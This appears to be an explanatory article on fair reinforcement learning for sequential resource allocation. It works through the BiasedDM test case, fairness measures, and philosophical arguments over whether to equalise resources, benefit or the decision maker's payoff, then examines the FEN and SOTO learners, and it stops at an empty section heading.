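# Training fair allocation policies when the fairness measure and the decision maker's utility are different quantities

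## The allocation problem, the learner and the test case

Fair resource allocation is the problem of dividing scarce goods fairly among several claimants. In the sequential version, a central party assigns goods as they come up, such as ride requests to drivers or places in a housing programme to families, so fairness depends on the whole history of assignments. Engineers can train a program to make these assignments by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out choices, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. The problem becomes more complicated when the central party has its own stake in who gets what.

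Suppose a small taxi firm has five drivers, and a dispatcher receives requests one at a time and can give each to any driver. The firm keeps 20 pence per trip from the first driver, 40 from the second, and so on up to a pound from the fifth. The owner wants income but has also promised all five drivers fair treatment. To judge whether the dispatcher has kept that promise, a driver will count trips, or perhaps takings, but is unlikely to count the firm's commission.

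Real platforms have uneven margins too. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. After it introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, its share varied from trip to trip, and it took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Drivers' mean share of the fare stayed at 75%, but only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more. The audit documents that the platform's gain and the driver's gain from a trip are different numbers. It does not establish that Uber sends trips to the drivers on whom it earns most, and it cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes in the same period. Matching alone can also produce unequal incomes. In the simulations in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*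 (2019), drivers who performed identically often ended up with vastly different incomes.

In general terms, the dispatcher is the decision maker, who assigns the resource and receives a payoff from each assignment. The drivers are the recipients. The system utility is the sum of the decision maker's payoffs over a run. Fairness here means an even spread among recipients, whoever they are. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of work, which requires an allocation to meet a stated standard, from work that tries to remove bias against groups defined by race, gender or age.

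### What the learner estimates

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, such as "if driver 2 is nearest, send driver 2". The learner receives a numerical reward after every action and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete run. Usually it gives later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. If the episode has a known length, γ can be 1.

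The action-value function, written Q, puts a number on a single choice. Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards that the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first situation s, first action a ]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the dispatcher can send a cab on either of two trips. One pays 5 and ends in a suburb from which the cab's future trips are worth 10; the other pays 3 and ends at a station from which they are worth 14. The Q-values are 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6, so the trip with the lower fare is the better choice. Q-learning learns these estimates from experience. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward it just received to γ times its highest estimate for any action in the new situation, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Deep Q-learning replaces the table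 of estimates with a neural network, which lets the learner generalise to situations it has not seen.

With several recipients, one number per step cannot show who got what. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) therefore uses a vector reward, a list with one entry per recipient. Summing or averaging each recipient's entries over time gives a running payoff vector Z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and Kumar and Yeoh compute fairness from Z. The designer decides what the entries measure. When driver 3 gets a trip, the designer can record (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) to count the trip or (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0) to record the firm's commission in pounds.

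### Central allocation and independent action

Much research on multi-agent learning assumes that each agent acts for itself. If two want the same resource, the first to arrive gets it, or a random draw breaks the tie. A dispatcher works differently. Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, describe a two-part arrangement in which every recipient's own estimator assigns Q-values to the actions open to that recipient, and a central allocator collects the values and chooses for everyone. The allocator solves an integer linear program, an optimisation over yes-or-no choices:

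maximise Σᵢ Σₐ xᵢ(a) · Q(oᵢ, a)

Here oᵢ is what recipient i observes, and xᵢ(a) is 1 if recipient i gets action a and 0 otherwise. Each recipient must get exactly one action, which may be to do nothing, and the chosen actions together cannot use more of any resource than is available.

The difference matters even with two drivers and two jobs. Say Ann's Q-values are 10 for an airport run and 8 for a short hop, and Ben's are 9 and 3. If Ann arrives first and picks for herself, she takes the airport run and Ben gets the short hop, for a total of 13. A central allocator gives Ann the short hop and Ben the airport run, for a total of 17. It can also enforce a fairness rule that no driver would volunteer for. The difference is in how decisions are made once the system is running. A designer can train the estimators together or separately under either arrangement.

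### Measuring fairness

A fairness function F turns the payoff vector Z into one number, which is larger for fairer outcomes. For example, if three drivers have made 2, 4 and 6 trips, then Z = (2, 4, 6).

**Variance** is the mean squared difference from the average, (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)². The average here is 4, the differences are −2, 0 and 2, and the variance is 8/3, or about 2.67. Since a larger variance means a less equal outcome, the fairness function is minus the variance, or about −2.67.

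**The coefficient of variation** is the standard deviation divided by the average, which here is √2.67 / 4 ≈ 0.41, again with a minus sign when used as a fairness function. Dividing by the average removes the effect of scale, so if all three drivers double their trips, the variance quadruples but the coefficient of variation stays at 0.41. *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (2022) includes a similar measure for drivers' net income, which compares each driver with the average of those who began in the same state. The two measures are identical when all drivers begin in the same state.

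**Maximin** looks only at the worst-off recipient. F(Z) = min(Z) = 2, and the policy tries to make that minimum as large as possible.

**The generalised Gini function** sorts the payoffs from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight: F(Z) = Σ wᵢz₍ᵢ₎ with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0. Kumar and Yeoh use the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so payoffs of 2, 4 and 6 give 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5. Other work requires the weights to sum to 1. Dividing by 1.75 to meet that requirement turns 5.5 into 3.14 and doesn't change how outcomes rank. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the function becomes maximin as the weight on the worst-off approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

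**Alpha-fairness** passes each payoff through a curve that flattens as the payoff grows, so that an extra trip counts for more when it goes to a driver with few:

F(Z) = Σ zᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≠ 1, and F(Z) = Σ log zᵢ for α = 1

At α = 0 the curve is a straight line and F is the plain total, 12. At α = 1 F is the sum of the natural logarithms of 2, 4 and 6, which is about 3.87, and at α = 2 it is −(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6) ≈ −0.92. Ranking outcomes by F at α = 1 gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the payoffs (here 2 × 4 × 6 = 48, and log 48 ≈ 3.87). That product is the Nash social welfare, which *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a popular measure alongside maximin and the generalised Gini function. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, F at α = 1 is minus infinity if even one recipient gets nothing.

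Two changes to the example show that these functions differ in more than their units. In the middle row of the table below, one trip has moved from the busiest driver to the least busy. In the last row, business has collapsed to one trip per driver.

| Trips per driver | Variance | Coefficient of variation | Minimum | Generalised Gini | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 2.67 | 0.41 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.87 |
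| 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 3 | 6.25 | 4.09 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |

The transfer counts as an improvement under every measure. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving some payoff from a better-off recipient to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, should raise the score. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) calls this condition equity and also requires impartiality (swapping two recipients' payoffs changes nothing) and efficiency (an outcome that is better for everybody scores higher). Maximin only partly meets the equity condition, because moving a trip from the driver with 6 to the driver with 4 leaves the minimum at 2.

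Variance and the coefficient of variation rate the collapse to one trip each as perfectly fair and rank it above both other rows, although all three drivers are worse off. Maximin, the generalised Gini function and alpha-fairness rank it last because they are social welfare functions, which depend on the size of the payoffs. Variance measures only spread, so a designer who uses it has to account for utility separately.

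### Weighing utility against fairness

Kumar and Yeoh do this with a weighted sum. Over an episode of T steps, the policy should maximise

(1 − β)U + βF

where U is the system utility, F is the fairness function applied to the final payoff vector, and the trade-off weight β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 only utility counts, and at β = 1 only fairness. In the general statement of the problem in their 2025 framework paper, Kumar and Yeoh define U as the sum of the entries of Z, which means that utility and fairness both come from the same list of numbers.

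No single β is correct, so it helps to consider all possible outcomes. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good in both utility and fairness and better in at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Moving along the frontier means giving up some utility for more fairness, or the reverse. If a policy falls short of the frontier, it is possible to improve utility or fairness without reducing the other.

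A weighted sum can miss points on the frontier. Suppose three possible outcomes have utility and fairness of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. But at any β, one of the two extremes scores at least 5 while the middle outcome scores 4, so no weight selects the middle one. The outcomes that some choice of weights does select form what Siddique and colleagues call the convex coverage set, a common stand-in for the full frontier. Sweeping β from 0 to 1 therefore traces only the parts of the frontier that bulge outwards.

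### BiasedDM

The taxi firm with five drivers is essentially a test case called BiasedDM, for "biased decision maker". Kumar and Yeoh (2025) introduced it in *DECAF* to highlight "a disconnect between fairness and utility", and they kept it in the 2026 paper. An episode lasts 100 steps. At each step, the decision maker gives one unit of the resource to one of five recipients. Giving it to recipient i yields the decision maker a payoff of 0.2 · i, so the five payoffs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The payoffs never change, and nothing a recipient does affects what happens next.

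The fairness function's payoff vector contains resource shares instead of these payoffs. Recipient i's share, zᵢ, is the number of steps at which i received the unit, divided by the number of steps so far. The fairness function is minus the variance of the five shares. Kumar and Yeoh compute the variance on accumulated rewards in the other four environments they test, so the use of shares here is deliberate.

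When there is a single unit to allocate per step, each recipient's estimator produces one Q-value for receiving it and one for going without. The central allocator's program then reduces to giving the unit to the recipient with the largest gap between the two. If the estimates reflect only the decision maker's immediate payoff, recipient 5 has the largest gap, 1.0, and always receives the unit. A fairer policy must sometimes narrow that gap or widen another recipient's.

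Because the payoffs are constant, the outcome depends only on the shares at the end of the episode. System utility is 20 · (z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃ + 4z₄ + 5z₅). Two policies serve as reference points.

| Policy | System utility | Variance | Minimum share | Generalised Gini | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recipient 5 | 100 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.0625 | −∞ |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3875 | −8.05 |

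Always serving recipient 5 earns the decision maker 1.0 for each of the 100 units, or 100 in total. The average share is 0.2; four recipients are 0.2 below it and one is 0.8 above, so the variance is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16. No allocation can be more unequal, since the shares always add up to 1. Under equal shares, each recipient gets 20 units and the decision maker collects 20 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) = 60, which is 40 less than the maximum of 100.

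Between these two points, utility depends on who gets the larger shares, which the variance does not measure. Shares of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for recipients 1 to 5 have a variance of 0.02 and yield a utility of 80. Reversing the order leaves the variance at 0.02 but lowers the utility to 40. The first allocation dominates the second, but a learner can determine this only if it has some access to the decision maker's payoffs.

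This is a problem for methods that use a single reward vector. The entries of Z sum to 1 whatever the policy does, so their total carries no information about utility, and fairness is not based on the payoffs of 0.2 to 1.0. Kumar and Yeoh call this a misaligned fairness signal, meaning that the reward intended to teach fairness is based on a different quantity from the utility it has to balance. They compare their own DECAF methods, which take in both quantities, with two earlier fair learners. FEN (Jiang and Lu, 2019) uses the coefficient of variation, while SOTO, presented in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020), optimises a social welfare function. Kumar and Yeoh write that in BiasedDM these learners can "either know the system utility, or the payoffs on which fairness is based". For example, when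 recipient 3 receives the unit, its entry in the reward vector can be either 0.6 or 1.

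## Deciding which quantity should be equal

Choosing whether to record 0.6 or 1 for recipient 3 means deciding which quantity should be equal across recipients. A third option is to record how much the unit benefited recipient 3. A designer can therefore build the payoff vector from the resources that recipients get, the benefit they draw from those resources, or the decision maker's payoff from serving them.

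Suppose a physiotherapy clinic has 60 sessions to divide among three patients. Each session adds 6 metres to Ada's walking distance, 3 metres to Bram's and 2 metres to Carla's. The clinic earns £10 from each session with Ada and £20 from each session with Bram or Carla.

| What the clinic equalises | Sessions (Ada, Bram, Carla) | Metres gained | Clinic's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20, 20, 20 | 120, 60, 40 | £200, £400, £400 |
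| Metres gained | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 60, 60 | £100, £400, £600 |
| Earnings | 30, 15, 15 | 180, 45, 30 | £300, £300, £300 |

Every row is equal in one column and unequal in the other two. Two quantities can both be equal across recipients only if the ratio between them is the same for every recipient. The variance can't show which row is fair, because it is zero in all three if the clinic computes it on the quantity it chose to equalize. The choice can change Carla's number of sessions from 15 to 30.

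### Benefit: the argument from need

The case for equalising benefit is that people need different amounts of a resource to achieve the same thing. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility, or satisfaction, from any given income as someone else does. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total, gives the disabled person less money because it produces more satisfaction elsewhere. That person then has less money as well as getting less satisfaction from it. Similarly, if the clinic simply maximised total metres gained, it would give Ada all 60 sessions.

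Equal resources avoid that result but do nothing about the disability. Sen makes this objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who compares people by their "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, and so gives the disabled person neither more nor less because of the disability. Sen sees an element of "fetishism" in treating goods as the advantage itself and ignoring what they do for people. He adds that the problem goes well beyond a few hard cases, since needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size.

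Satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit, though. Equalizing it would give extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to feel as content as others do after a sandwich and a beer. A disabled person with a sunny temperament might get no help. Sen proposes comparing "basic capabilities" instead, meaning whether people can do basic things such as move about, feed themselves adequately and take part in community life. The clinic's metres are a measure of this kind, and a patient's cheerfulness doesn't affect them. But most resources affect several capabilities. If the sessions also strengthened patients' hands, someone would have to decide how many metres of walking a firmer grip is worth, and Sen accepts that such weights depend on the society.

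### Resources: the argument from expensive tastes

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a different conclusion from similar cases. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), he describes a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with modest needs. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he must leave them unequal sums. Most people would accept a larger sum for the blind child but resist one for the playboy, although both need more money than the poet to be equally well off.

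A defender of equal welfare could exclude tastes like the playboy's, but Dworkin has another objection that is harder to answer. Jack and Jill have the same resources, health and day-to-day enjoyment, but Jill has much higher standards for what makes a life valuable, so she rates hers low while Jack rates his high. Dworkin sees no reason to move money from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs. A transfer might make sense if Jill had more to regret, but she can reasonably regret only the lack of things she was entitled to. Deciding what she was entitled to already requires a theory of fair shares, so equal welfare can't provide that theory. This argument is aimed at people's own judgments of their lives and has much less force against a measure like metres walked.

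Equal resources are hardest to defend when people's needs differ. Arneson (1989) describes Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities except that Smith needs expensive crutches. If they get equal resources, Smith spends most of his share on the crutches, and it seems forced to call them equal in any way that matters.

In the second part of his essay, Dworkin calls a division of resources equal if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own, according to the course notes *Dworkin on equality of resources*. A person born blind would prefer a sighted person's bundle, so Dworkin adds an imaginary insurance market. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), the notes for another course, explains that we ask how much cover against a disability the average person would have bought without knowing who had it. The state then collects the premiums and pays out the benefits.

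The clinic could copy this by setting need weights in advance. If people who did not yet know their injuries would have agreed to double the sessions for an injury like Carla's, the clinic can give Ada and Bram a weight of 1 each and Carla a weight of 2, then compare sessions divided by weight. The results are equal when Ada and Bram get 15 sessions each and Carla gets 30.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that the important distinction is between choice and luck. Some people get little welfare from their resources because they buy food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, instead of a street market, and others because they need dialysis. Cohen would compensate the dialysis patients but not the Fortnum's customers. Carla's 2 metres per session could likewise reflect a severe injury or a habit of skipping her exercises at home, and nobody can tell which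 from the number alone.

Cohen also describes a man with paralysed legs whose arms move very well but hurt badly afterwards. Cohen thinks egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if he were perfectly happy, which counts against equal welfare. They would also pay for an expensive painkiller even though he has no trouble moving his arms, which counts against equal resources. Cohen's own proposal, "equal access to advantage", covers both problems because the man could not have avoided either. But applying it takes a lot of information. Cohen admits, for example, that it is often very hard to say whether grumpy people are responsible for their grumpiness. Another objection is that measuring everyone's welfare would require intolerable surveillance. Cohen treats this as a reason to limit the pursuit of equal welfare, not as evidence that welfare is the wrong quantity.

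### The decision maker's payoff

None of these arguments supports equalising what the decision maker earns. When the clinic earns £300 on each patient, Ada walks 180 metres further and Carla 30, and the patients have no reason to care that the earnings match.

If the payoff measures what each recipient contributes, then rewarding contribution is a reason not to equalise it. Sen takes seriously the view that people deserve to get what they have produced, as a claim that doesn't depend on welfare. Bram and Carla each bring in twice as much per session as Ada, so a principle of reward for contribution would give them more sessions than her, but equalising the earnings gives each of them half as many as she gets.

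The exception is a payoff that is strictly proportional to the recipient's benefit. When Uber took a fixed 25% of every fare, its revenue from a driver was always a third of what the driver kept, so equalising one would have equalised the other. That stopped being true once its share began to vary from trip to trip. Correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose a firm takes £1 per trip plus 10% of what the driver earns, and one driver makes short trips that earn £10 each while another makes long trips that earn £30 each. The firm gets £2 from a short trip and £4 from a long one. To equalise its revenue from the two drivers, it must assign two short trips for every long one, so the first driver earns £20 for every £30 the second earns.

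The decision maker's payoff still matters, but as system utility.

### Equal data rates on the internet

Network engineers have had a similar argument about data rates. When a link is overloaded, computers that use TCP, the internet's main protocol for managing transmissions, slow down until the connections sharing the link have roughly equal rates. Engineers call the traffic on one connection a flow, so they call this standard flow rate fairness. Briscoe (2007) called it "bonkers" in *Flow Rate Fairness*.

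Briscoe argues that a data rate measures neither benefit nor cost. The benefit per bit of a text message and of a video might differ by a factor of ten billion. The cost depends on how much a user's traffic restricts everyone else's, which Briscoe measures as congestion volume: the user's data rate times the fraction of traffic that the link can't carry, added up over time. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry 450, the excess is 50 out of 500, or 10%. After half a second, they have caused 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. Either user alone on the line would cause none at the same rate. Briscoe would make users accountable for this cost, for example through a monthly limit, and let them judge the benefit, since only the user knows what a transfer is worth.

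Briscoe also thinks that engineers are wrong to compare flows, because only people can have a claim to fair treatment. Anyone can get a larger share by opening more flows or keeping them open for longer. He compares this to a refugee camp that divides each loaf equally among the people queuing for it, while one person joins every queue. The taxi firm would have the same problem if a driver could register twice.

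In *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, Floyd and Allman (2008) offer a different view without attempting a rebuttal. They defend roughly equal rates as a simple rule that had worked, though imperfectly, for 20 years. The rule requires little from the network and gives every user a reasonable chance of getting some capacity. They doubt that Briscoe's principle, "you get what you pay for", has general support. But they concede that equal rates are difficult to enforce and that engineers don't agree on what counts as a flow.

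Others replied on mailing lists. Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, objected that internet providers maximise profit, so they want to give their most profitable customers a bigger share. That may well describe the providers' utility, but it doesn't make the resulting shares fair. Cieslak (2008), in *Does TCP Need an Overhaul?*, suggested that fairness was probably never a design goal of TCP. A later proposal, *Slowdown as a metric for congestion control fairness*, comes closer to measuring benefit. It starts from the observation that users typically care how long a transfer takes, and that equal rates don't produce equitable completion times.

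Briscoe is convincing about what a data rate fails to measure, but Floyd and Allman make a good point about the expense of replacing it. Briscoe's congestion volume is a fourth candidate for the quantity to equalise, the burden that serving one recipient places on the others. In BiasedDM, every assignment uses exactly one unit, so equal shares already equalise that burden.

### Ride-hailing and homelessness services

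Ride-hailing serves both drivers and passengers, and each group needs a different fairness quantity. Kumar (2025), in *Towards Fair Sequential Resource Allocation*, uses income for drivers and geographic fairness for passengers. According to *Why fairness in temporal resource allocation?*, the interest in geography arose from Kumar's study of NeurADP, a program that matches passengers to shared taxis. NeurADP could serve a much higher fraction of requests than was usual, but it left the suburbs disproportionately under-served. A fairness function based on drivers' incomes could have missed this, because drivers can earn equal amounts without ever going to the suburbs.

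To measure passenger fairness, Kumar divided Manhattan into 10 areas and compared 100 groups of passengers, one for each pair of origin and destination areas. For drivers, income reflects benefit more closely than a trip count does, but it also depends on how long they work. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises Dworkin's theory as "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". On that view, someone who chooses to work fewer hours can fairly earn less. A designer who agrees should compare income per hour.

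Fairness in homelessness services also has to be measured between groups, because households enter the system, get help or don't, and leave. In such cases Kumar and Yeoh give each group an entry in the payoff vector, and Kumar reports results for several ways of dividing people up. The choice of division can reverse the direction of a disparity. Kumar's analysis of power cuts in Texas during a 2021 winter storm found a mean relative difference between Hispanic and White populations of 26.7% in rural areas, but −3.66% for all counties combined.

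The choice between equalising resources and equalising benefit can matter just as much. Suppose a housing programme has 200 places, and a place lowers a family's chance of becoming homeless again by 30 percentage points and a single adult's by 10. If each group gets 100 places, the programme prevents 30 returns to homelessness among families and 10 among single adults. To equalise the number prevented, it has to give 50 places to families and 150 to single adults. It then prevents 15 in each group, or 30 overall instead of 40, so ten more households become homeless again than when places are split equally.

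### A rule for choosing

A reasonable rule is to equalise resources by default, and to equalise benefit instead when a unit of the resource helps some recipients much more than others because of circumstances they did not choose. Equalising benefit also requires a measure of benefit that doesn't rely on how satisfied recipients feel. If needs clearly differ but no such measure exists, the designer can compare resources divided by need weights, as the clinic did with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The fairness function should exclude the decision maker's payoff unless that payoff is proportional to the recipients' benefit.

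Resources are the default because they are easy to count. Dworkin notes that even an official who wants equal welfare may sensibly settle for equal incomes if he knows nothing about people's tastes. But this default leaves people like Arneson's Smith worse off whenever the designer fails to look for differences in need.

To apply the rule, a designer has to know who counts as one recipient and whether anyone can gain by appearing as several. The designer also has to know whether all units of the resource are equally good, which is true of identical sessions but not of taxi trips. The next step is to estimate how much a unit benefits each recipient and how the decision maker's payoff relates to that benefit. Records can supply much of this information, but they are less likely to show why one recipient benefits less than another, so somebody has to judge that before training starts.

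BiasedDM specifies the decision maker's payoffs but not how much a unit benefits a recipient, so resource shares are by default the right quantity to equalize. That would change if, for example, recipient 1 needed two units to get the benefit that the others get from one, through no choice of its own. Equal benefit would then require a share of 1/3 for recipient 1 and 1/6 for each of the others, and system utility would be about 53 instead of 60.

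## How fair learners with a single reward vector work

A good policy for BiasedDM would keep the resource shares nearly equal and, within that limit, earn as much as possible for the decision maker. FEN and SOTO, the two earlier methods that Kumar and Yeoh compare with their own, have to use one reward vector for both aims. One vector is enough when the same reward measures both efficiency and the quantity that should be equal.

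Neither method has a central allocator. Each recipient runs its own policy and competes with the others for whatever is available.

### FEN's reward

In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) introduced the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN) for sharing resources such as processor time and network bandwidth. They assume that a recipient's reward at each step is "only related to its occupied resources". A recipient's utility uᵢ is its average reward per step so far, and ū is the mean utility across all recipients.

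The aim is a small coefficient of variation, but no recipient controls that number alone, so Jiang and Lu split it up. Since resources are scarce and selfish recipients would use them up anyway, they argue that one recipient's behaviour barely changes ū. Its own contribution to inequality is then roughly (uᵢ − ū)²/ū², and FEN rewards it for staying close to the mean:

r̂ᵢ = (ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

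The constant c is the largest reward available in one step, so the numerator measures how fully the recipients together use the resources. The denominator grows as recipient i moves further above or below the mean. The small constant ε, which is 0.1 in the experiments, prevents division by zero.

Suppose four recipients share one resource that yields 1 per step, and one of them always holds it, so ū is 0.25. A recipient that has held it for exactly a quarter of the steps gets a reward of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. One that has held it for 20% or 30% of the steps is a fifth below or above the mean and gets 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.83. One that has held it for every step gets 0.25/3.1 ≈ 0.08, less than the 0.23 for one that has never held it.

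FEN has no trade-off weight like β. Its reward formula fixes the balance between fairness and efficiency, and heavily favours fairness. With ε at 0.1, a deviation of 10% from the mean halves a recipient's reward, so removing that deviation raises the reward as much as doubling everyone's average would. The reviews on the NeurIPS page for *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) include the objection that this formula is fairly arbitrary and that many others would have the same proven properties.

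### The controller and its sub-policies

A single policy has trouble learning from this reward, because the right action in a given situation depends on how the recipient is doing compared with the others. FEN therefore gives each recipient four sub-policies and a controller that picks one every 25 or 50 steps, depending on the task.

The first sub-policy learns from the ordinary reward, so it becomes greedy. The other three get no task reward. Each instead earns a reward for reaching situations in which the controller would be likely to pick it, plus a bonus for acting randomly, and this makes their behaviour differ. The controller learns from r̂ᵢ. To compute r̂ᵢ, a recipient needs ū, which it can receive directly or estimate by "gossip", repeatedly averaging its own figure with those of its neighbours.

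After training, the controller tended to choose the greedy sub-policy when its recipient was below the mean and one of the others when the recipient was above it. When Jiang and Lu plotted where those other sub-policies went in a game with three fixed targets, each stayed in a different corner, away from the targets. So FEN achieves fairness by having recipients who are ahead leave resources to others, but it doesn't influence which of the others benefit. In BiasedDM, the decision maker's utility differs by 0.8 depending on whether recipient 1 or recipient 5 takes the free unit.

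### From equal reward to equal allocation

Jiang and Lu prove two propositions about recipients who all maximise their fair-efficient reward over an endless run.

Jiang and Lu state in Proposition 1 that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning here that no recipient could get more without another getting less. If some of the resource went unused, the recipients could divide the remainder in proportion to what they already had. Every ratio uᵢ/ū would stay the same while ū rose, so everyone's reward would rise, and the original policies could not have been optimal. Optimal policies therefore use all of the resource. If another outcome still gave someone more and nobody less, the total reward would be higher, which Jiang and Lu take to be impossible when the resource is fully used.

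By Proposition 2, the resulting allocation is equal. If it were not, recipients above the mean could give up resources until they reached the mean, and the others could take those resources. Repeating this would eventually raise everyone's fair-efficient reward, so again the original policies could not have been optimal.

Both proofs treat reward as a stand-in for resources. The last step in the proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the total reward is fixed when all resources are used. In BiasedDM, the unit is fully used whether it always goes to recipient 1 or always to recipient 5, but the total payoff is 20 in the first case and 100 in the second. The conclusion still holds, because one recipient can gain units only if another loses them. But it is of little use to the decision maker, since both outcomes are Pareto efficient in this sense.

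A bigger problem with Proposition 2 is that its argument shows all the uᵢ are equal, which means an equal allocation only if equal rewards come from equal resources. If each unit given to recipient i yields vᵢ, and i gets a share zᵢ of the steps, then uᵢ = vᵢzᵢ, so equal utilities require shares proportional to 1/vᵢ. For example, if the only recipients are 3 and 5 of BiasedDM, with payoffs of 0.6 and 1.0, their average payoffs are equal, at 0.375 each, when recipient 3 gets 62.5% of the units and recipient 5 gets 37.5%.

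Jiang and Lu's premise, read literally, allows this case, because each recipient's payoff depends only on whether it has the unit. The proposition needs the stronger premise that a unit yields the same reward whoever gets it.

Another reviewer wanted a formal proof that FEN minimises the coefficient of variation. This request seems partly unfair, since the coefficient is zero when utilities are equal. But the propositions cover only optimal policies, and a trained network may be far from optimal.

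### SOTO's welfare function

Zimmer and colleagues presented SOTO ("self-oriented, team-oriented") at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. They criticised FEN because it implicitly assumes that recipients have equal access to resources, and because a low coefficient of variation does not guarantee efficiency. SOTO instead maximises a social welfare function φ that satisfies impartiality, equity and efficiency, which Siddique and colleagues also use as conditions. Zimmer and colleagues define efficiency to mean that φ rises if somebody gets more and nobody gets less.

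The generalised Gini function meets all three only if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing. If the weights are equal, the function is a plain total of the payoffs, and it fails equity because a transfer between recipients doesn't change that total. If all the weight is on the worst-off recipient, it fails efficiency, because raising payoffs of 2, 4 and 6 to 2, 4 and 9 leaves the score at 2.

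An impartial function can't treat an entry differently because it belongs to recipient 5, so in BiasedDM it can't correct for a payoff that is larger only because of who received the unit. The designer has to make any such correction before building the vector.

SOTO aims to maximise φ(J₁, …, Jₙ), where Jₖ is the discounted sum of rewards that recipient k can expect under the current policies. Applying φ to expected rewards is different from averaging φ over episodes. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the start of each episode and gives all 100 units to one of two recipients. Ignoring discounting, each can expect 50 units, so with Gini weights of 1 and 1/2 the welfare is 50 + 25 = 75, the same as for an equal split. But every episode ends with shares of 0 and 100, which give a welfare of only 50. BiasedDM evaluates each episode by its final shares, so a policy could do well on SOTO's objective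 and still fail its test.

### One gradient step

SOTO improves its policies by gradient ascent: it works out how a small change in a policy's parameters θ would affect welfare, then moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. By the chain rule,

∂φ/∂θ = Σₖ (∂φ/∂Jₖ) · (∂Jₖ/∂θ)

The first factor is the value to society of a small increase in recipient k's return. Under the generalised Gini function, it is the weight given to k's rank. Under alpha-fairness, it is Jₖ^(−α), which is large for recipients who have little. The second factor is the effect of the parameter on k's return.

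For example, suppose a policy divides ten trips between two recipients and has one parameter, the probability p that a trip goes to recipient A. Each trip counts as 1, and the Gini weights are 1 and 1/2.

1. At p = 0.3, the expected returns are 3 for A and 7 for B, and the welfare is 3 × 1 + 7 × 1/2 = 6.5.
2. Raising p changes A's return at a rate of 10 and B's at a rate of −10.
3. A is worse off and carries the weight of 1, so the gradient is 10 × 1 − 10 × 1/2 = 5.
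4. With a step size of 0.02, p rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, to 0.4. The returns are now 4 and 6, and the welfare is 7.

Further steps raise p to 0.5, where both recipients expect five trips and the welfare peaks at 7.5. If p rises above 0.5, B is worse off than A, so the weights swap and the gradient becomes −5, which pushes p back toward 0.5.

Now suppose the designer records the decision maker's payoffs, 0.6 for a trip by A and 1.0 for a trip by B. At p = 0.3, the returns are 1.8 and 7, and the gradient is 6 × 1 − 10 × 1/2 = 1. It is still 1 at p = 0.5, because A's recorded total of 3 is still below B's 5. The learner therefore keeps moving trips to A until p reaches 0.625, the same uneven split that Proposition 2 produces for recipients 3 and 5. Both methods calculate correctly from the numbers in the vector, but only the designer can ensure that those are the numbers that should be equal.

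### Self-oriented and team-oriented networks

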